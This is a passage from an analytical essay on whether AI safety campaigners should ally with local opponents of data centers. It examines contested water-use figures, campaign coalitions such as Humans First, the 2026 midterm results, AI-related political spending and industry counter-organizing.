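Masley thought even this was misleading, because 169 liters a second was the most Google could draw. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same limit and used about a fifth of it. Masley therefore expected about 3.8 million liters a day in Cerrillos. That is 1.39 billion liters a year, or 27% of what the residents used. (Masley miscalculated the annual total as 1.77 billion.) Hao kept the maximum because researchers have not agreed on how much to discount it and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it asked to raise the limit at three data centers in Aragon, Spain, by 48%.

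The average is the better figure for comparing a year's water use, but a town's pipes and treatment works have to handle the maximum on the hottest day. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, find that a data center's use on its busiest day is often six times its daily average. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Wisconsin, where Microsoft asked for up to 700,000 gallons a day for a facility that would use only 23,000 on average. Microsoft could truthfully call that a small amount of water even though the town would also be right to call it a large demand on its system.

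Han and colleagues project that data centers will take about 1% of the US public water supply in 2030 if they become no more efficient with water. They would still need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million. The strain falls on particular places, such as Newton County, Georgia. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day there, an official at the water authority replied, "we just don't have the water."

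### Campaign figures about water

Hao's other correction concerned the difference between withdrawing water (taking it from a source) and consuming it (not returning it). The book had said that AI worldwide could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027. The underlying study gave that as the amount withdrawn, mostly by power plants that return it, and put consumption at about a tenth as much. Estimates also vary with what researchers include. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) reports an analysis in which cooling accounts for only about 4% of AI's water footprint, and power generation and chip factories account for the rest.

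Confusion over these categories probably explains some of the most alarming numbers. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, says that data centers in those states consume 10.4 million acre-feet, or 3.4 trillion gallons. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts the direct consumption of all American data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate of 211 billion for the electricity they used in 2023. Even the larger figure is a sixteenth of Amir's. Amir's headline is based on Ceres' *Water Behind the Watts*, which is about water used to generate power, so the total probably includes water that power plants return or use for other customers.

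Food & Water Watch, a likely partner for AI safety groups, has also published a doubtful figure. *Trump's Big Tech Pledge Won't Do* (2026) quotes a projection from the group's report *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) that American data centers could use 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028 "just to cool AI servers". That is five to nine times what Han and colleagues expect data centers to withdraw for cooling in 2030. The figure would be more plausible if it included water for power plants.

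Other comparisons are accurate for only a few data centers. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* compares one data center's water use to that of a city of 50,000 people. Google's site in Iowa, which Masley believes uses more water than any other, takes about a billion gallons a year, or 55 gallons a day for each of 50,000 people. The comparison is reasonable for that site but not for a typical one, because that site alone accounts for about an eighteenth of the Water Foundation's national total.

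### Bills, air and noise

Complaints about electricity bills have better support. Han and colleagues cite a projection that data centers will use 6.7 to 12% of American electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Utilities have to build power lines and plants to serve them. Understanding AI, which considers the water issue greatly exaggerated, accepts that utilities sometimes pass these costs on to all their customers. Whether a particular data center raises bills depends on its contract. A company that pays for its own upgrades could even lower its neighbors' bills by helping to cover the grid's fixed costs.

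Air pollution depends on where the power comes from. The Aula Fellowship's *Climate Claims in Data Center Politics* (2026) points out that gas turbines at a data center emit toxic nitrogen dioxide. A data center that uses grid power causes pollution at power plants instead, often far from the people at the hearing. Saving water can increase pollution because waterless cooling can take more electricity. At one company's planned campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand by 25 to 35% compared with waterless cooling.

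Data center noise is a real problem for people who live close enough to hear it, and The Aula Fellowship says even low-frequency sound can harm health. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), data centers cause noise and air pollution, and building them occasionally disrupts nearby water supplies. These are probably the safest complaints to repeat, because even a leading critic of the backlash accepts them.

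With local evidence for each claim, an AI safety group could therefore say honestly that a data center may overload a town's water system on hot days, raise bills if other customers pay for the upgrades, pollute the air if it burns gas on site, and disturb its neighbors. The group should not say that data centers are draining the country's water or that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. It could also ask companies to publish their peak water use, as Han and colleagues recommend. Becker (2026), in *Data centers are guzzling California’s water. We have no idea how much*, blames weak disclosure rules for keeping Californians uninformed.

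Even accurate testimony about wells may be a distraction. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and then posts constantly about zoning reform, which makes people doubt that the asteroid is real. The essay makes an exception for politics that the cause requires, such as regulating computing power. That exception would cover a data center for training the most capable models, but not its effect on groundwater.

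### Friction in London and on the labor left

The joint march in London in February 2026 showed how a shared platform can put off supporters. Understanding AI reported that Phil Hazelden, the programmer who thinks AI could end humanity, called most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and disliked what he saw as a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. One speaker had treated nuclear power for data centers as an obvious evil. Hazelden said afterward that he might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group he disliked.

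Transformer's reporter also noticed the mixture. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple hardly mentioned AI. Hazelden is only one person, and PauseAI UK was pleased with the march. But losing supporters who came because they worry about extinction may hurt a small safety group the most.

Several marchers told the reporter that people mostly use AI for frivolous things such as memes. That view is compatible with fearing AI, since people can waste a powerful technology on trivial tasks, but the belief that AI doesn't work is not. One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* thought the left wanted to suppress AI because of its harms, and another replied that the left's view was closer to "AI is a scam".

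Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance rather than as something new. This helps explain why Sanders's remarks about human survival alienated some of them, even though they take AI's effects on jobs seriously. A union member could support the same halt to construction as a safety group and still be embarrassed to stand beside a speaker on superintelligence.

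### An earlier argument about AI art

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, argued against a similar alliance in December 2022, when artists were protesting against AI-generated images on ArtStation. Some of his friends wanted to back the artists' demand for stricter copyright law because it might slow AI. Barnett replied that AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that restricting one changes the kind of AI companies build. He argued that a copyright law could leave models to learn mainly from works more than 95 years old and deprive researchers of data they need to make models safe. He added that the law might be hard to replace with a better one later.

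This applies less to data centers, because limits on computing power are closer to what AI safety groups want than limits on data are. Barnett also thought such an alliance would be sensible, though desperate, if very powerful AI were less than five years away. A campaigner who expects extinction as soon as Laiba Rehman does could argue that this exception applies now. Barnett had little objection to people who openly said they wanted a delay for different reasons than the artists did.

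### Allying without endorsing

The best reply to Masley depends on that openness. The allies against Keystone XL never had to repeat each other's reasons. *We are fighting a shared battle* adds that the same actors are responsible for many of AI's different harms, which gives allies a common opponent. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* goes further, because its author would tolerate parts of a data center moratorium to strengthen the opposition to AI, despite not considering a moratorium good policy. A group that did this would have to admit its reservations to avoid misleading people about its own views, even if it said nothing misleading about water.

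A safety group can stay silent about an ally's claims without endorsing them, at least at a march where each group carries its own signs. That silence is harder to defend when the group puts its name to a leaflet with a figure it knows is wrong. The group could sign joint demands but not joint fact sheets, and answer honestly when a resident or reporter asks about water use.

A safety group that answers questions honestly may lose few allies. According to *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, arguments about the benefits and drawbacks of data centers change support for them by only a few percentage points. Residents who learned that a figure for a data center's water use was wrong would probably still oppose the data center. For the same reason, a safety group would gain little by repeating the figure.

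Refusing allies can damage credibility too. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argues that people distrust warnings about AI because they associate them with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety group that corrected residents' claims about water but never criticized the developer would look like part of the industry. Masley faces this suspicion. Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers* describes him as an independent writer supported by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and one reader jokingly called him a mouthpiece for billionaires.

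An alliance could also damage residents' credibility. Leicht warns that genuine local campaigns can lose credibility if people suspect them of astroturfing, or presenting an organized campaign as a spontaneous one. If a national AI safety group gave local opponents money or staff, a developer could cite that help to portray the town's opposition as the work of outsiders. Publicly disclosing the help would make the accusation less damaging.

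Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global made the opposite case in London, telling the marchers that when so many different people say the same thing, "maybe it's time to listen." Agreement among unlikely allies is good evidence when they reach the same conclusion independently. The marchers agreed that AI should slow down, but an illustrator's fear of losing work is not evidence that AI could cause extinction. A politician could see the variety of marchers and conclude that their demand is popular while still doubting that the danger is real.

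An unexpected messenger can help more if the message is about the danger itself. The extinction warning that preceded PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September came from inside Anthropic, a company with reason to reassure the public, though the hacking news may have caused some of the sign-ups. An experiment could separate the effects by showing people the same warning signed by a safety group, by an AI company employee, or by a safety group and a residents' group together. Researchers should ask participants both whether they believe the warning and whether they support a pause, because an alliance could increase support for a pause without changing belief in the danger.

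## How political parties and the AI industry respond

An alliance that wins public support can still suffer setbacks if one party adopts its cause and the other rejects it. Rules that only one party supports may not survive the next election. For example, presidents of different parties repeatedly reversed each other's decisions on the Keystone XL pipeline. Companies can also campaign against the alliance or offer one partner enough to make it leave.

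### How opinion divides by party

In the CBS exit poll in November, opposition to a local data center was 25 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, although most Republicans opposed one too. The parties are much closer on AI itself. In a 2025 Pew poll cited in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In another poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. The questions differed between polls, but the results suggest that an AI safety group that takes up data centers is moving from an issue the parties nearly agree on to a more partisan one.

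The partisan gap on data centers seems to have grown during 2026. In July, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes had become more negative and more polarized over six months. Republicans were turning against data centers too. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reported that opposition to having one near home had risen across the political spectrum since January. Views of AI's effect on the environment changed similarly. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported a September poll in which the share of people who were very or extremely concerned had risen from 41% to 53% in a year, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase.

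Voters also increasingly associate data centers with Republicans. POLITICO found that by October nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build them, up from 38% in January. Forty-seven percent said they would be more likely to support a Democratic candidate who opposed a local data center, compared with 36% for a Republican who did. Campaign advertising may have contributed. In battleground races, 579 advertisements mentioned data centers, almost all of them negatively, and Democrats ran nearly 80% of these advertisements.

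Some Republicans have tried to align themselves with opponents of data centers. Governor Abbott of Texas, who had once promoted data centers, said in August that the companies had "dug their own grave". Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* reports that Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, attacked his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become a global AI hub. A progressive strategist warned Democrats in October that President Trump might suddenly change sides too.

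### Humans First

Humans First tried to bring both parties into one campaign on AI, but the arrangement lasted about a month. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying group, incorporated the organization in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement for AI safety. Alex McCoy led its left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer and longtime Trump supporter, led the conservative one. In April it became a conservative organization with Kremer as chair. McCoy helped set up a separate group for the left and has since departed.

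Kremer told Transformer that people on each side would not trust an organization with official ties to the other. Criticism from the right also seems to have contributed significantly to the split. Investors and commentators with influence in the White House had attacked the group's links to effective altruism, which they regard as left-wing.

Humans First then turned to data centers and planned a national day of protest for July 18. Local groups signed up to hold their own events, and opponents intended to gather in at least 125 places. *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) called it the first coordinated national effort of its kind.

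Despite flooding and wildfire smoke, more than 30 people in Kenilworth, New Jersey, protested against a data center planned by the company CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, an organizer who supports neither party, had received emails from progressives who feared that Humans First also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights, but she went ahead. On the day of the protest, she first learned from a journalist that Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The protesters included Democrats, Republicans and critics of both parties. None of those who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name.

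The result was mixed for the safety campaigners who started the group. People who disagreed about almost everything else turned out together, but they came because of the data center, and many did not know the national organization's position on AI models.

Kremer still speaks about the dangers of AI itself. She signed a letter in May that thanked Trump for considering an order to vet dangerous AI models, and she has said the technology "could wipe us off the face of the planet", according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. Data centers now take up much, but not all, of the group's public activity. The group also lost support on the right because free-market conservatives disliked its campaign against data centers.

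### What the November elections showed

Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats.

Many of the winners had campaigned against data centers. Mansoor (2026) reported in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that the Democratic governors-elect of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoria. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, wants a pause like the one her predecessor vetoed. Democrats also took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

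These governors could affect AI development more than any township, especially if Texas is among the states that pause construction. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centers. That would be far more than local opponents have achieved so far. But the new governors haven't taken office yet, and a short pause would mostly delay construction.

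The elections are weaker evidence that voters chose candidates because of AI. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but even more cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Hashim also concluded that AI had not decided most votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In Michigan's Senate race, Republican Mike Rogers had supported a pause in data center construction but lost to Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, who favored a local moratorium.

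The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on data centers alone. The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota. In Ohio, voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other communities banned data centers outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But these measures were about buildings, and a megawatt limit applies equally to a site that trains AI models and one that stores bank records.

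### Political money for and against AI rules

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, with $27.9 million coming from those that favor light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want stricter rules. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes a further $64 million in Ohio's Senate race to the cryptocurrency industry, so the Democrat Sherrod Brown's victory there was mainly a defeat for crypto money.

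| Committees | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | All four Democrats Gage names won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by veterans of Democratic politics | All six candidates it opposed lost |
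| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Public First, the safety-aligned network, supports candidates from both parties because it wants both to take responsibility for AI safety. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance instead try to turn AI industry money into a political liability. Between them, the two groups opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. All ten lost, but Gage cautions that the groups' effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

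In the races Gage lists, Public First and the two populist committees never took opposite sides over the same seat, but they often helped opposite parties. In Texas, where Democrats at every level had campaigned on data centers, Public First supported two Republicans for the House. A safety group has good reason to want Republican allies in Congress, but a left-wing partner could easily see money for a Republican as a betrayal.

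The most expensive contest was between the industry and the safety network. Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th district. Leading the Future, the industry's committee, spent over $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

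After that, the AI committees mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's network reportedly spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

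Public First's funding could create a different problem for an alliance. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though it barred at least some of that money from being used in elections, and Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to the network. Residents who distrust AI companies may not welcome help from people funded by one. A group such as PauseAI would have to explain that it is separate from the committees that share some of its aims.

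### Federal rules that override state laws

Leading the Future wants a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws, which is known as preemption. Such a law could cancel New York's RAISE Act and the audits that Illinois requires. It would not necessarily affect county zoning decisions, so AI safety groups could lose much of what they have won while residents who oppose data centers lose nothing. Federal limits on local zoning or moratoria would instead hurt those residents directly and leave state rules for AI models in place.

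The main bill on the subject in this Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027, with narrower preemption and required testing and approval for the most powerful models. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver.

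Even a large Democratic majority would need Republican help. With 56 senators, Democrats would be four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Using Hashim's figures, Democrats would need

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators and 290 − 261 = 29 Republican representatives.

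Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill because the defeat could make him doubt his advisers, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain. An alliance that made AI safety look like a Democratic cause would make those Republican votes harder to win.

Democrats are also divided. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe progressives who want moratoria and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer agreements that benefit local communities, and a group that has adopted safety demands such as independent audits of advanced models. One party insider called them "various tribes warring in the dark". The party could therefore make data centers its own issue without adopting the safety groups' demands.

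### How the industry organized

In September OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with several construction unions. Its launch statement describes it as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). It plans to begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027 and hopes in return to prevent moratoria. Electricians and pipefitters from the unions can speak at hearings as local workers, which is support the companies could not easily buy.

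*AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reported that an organization backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president said it had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states. The number of organizations that reported lobbying on data centers doubled in a year, according to *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026).

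So far the industry has gained little from this spending. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It finished the elections with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it started with. The American Infrastructure Alliance could do better because it targets officials who have to write rules, and they may be easier to persuade than voters.

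### Accusations against the campaigners

Several industry supporters have said that the protests are not genuine. Andreessen shared a thread claiming that Humans First was really a socialist organization, and others called it a front for effective altruists. One Republican consultant said, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in its photographs were AI-generated.

The accusation about effective altruism is partly true. The Center for AI Safety helped create Humans First. By early 2024, the center had received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder rooted in effective altruism. Humans First has not repaid the center's loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. The evidence does not support the claim that the local opposition was artificial. Kenilworth residents were already going to council meetings about the data center, and Transformer found no record that Humans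 First had paid for the Facebook advertisements Spaziani remembered. Publishing the size of the loan would help the group answer its critics.

These accusations are about American donors and activists. Showing that a foreign government was behind the opposition would require evidence of money or instructions from abroad. Even proof that one group took foreign money would not explain why voters in dozens of places with different local disputes supported restrictions by such large margins.

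Opponents can also hold a whole movement responsible for violence by a few people. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead Leading the Future's advocacy arm, compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille, although she took no part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In Kenilworth, Spaziani responded to questions about January 6 by turning the conversation back to the data center. The Clamshell Alliance had responded to similar fears by holding a legal rally at Seabrook, which divided the group.

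### Whether better offers would satisfy local opponents

Many companies signed pledges on electricity costs early in 2026, and companies have since begun offering towns more. In August, Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centers. In October, Trump urged developers to pay nearby communities a "dividend" and claimed that very unpopular data centers had become extremely popular after a financial deal.

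The best evidence for this approach comes from the industry. In an Ohio poll by the American Infrastructure Alliance, 67% had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one. Nichols reports that those numbers reversed when data center companies pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. But people answering a poll can take a pledge at face value, while residents at a hearing also hear from neighbors who expect the company to break it. Opposition kept rising after the electricity pledges, and Ohio's voters approved one restriction after another in November.

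Elected officials may be easier to satisfy. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, once celebrated Amazon's plans for data centers, but in August he signed an order setting strict new requirements for developers. According to Axios, it covers electricity costs, jobs, transparency, environmental protection and the influence of local governments, none of which is the safety of AI models. In September, the House passed a bill asking states to consider how to stop data centers from raising power bills. This would have been a similar settlement at the national level, but the Senate did not pass it.

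A governor who has promised a moratorium could end it after winning terms like Shapiro's, even if many residents still objected. Safety groups would then lose the pause without gaining any rules for AI models. They could reduce that risk by getting Democrats who already favor independent audits to introduce such rules before governors begin negotiating.
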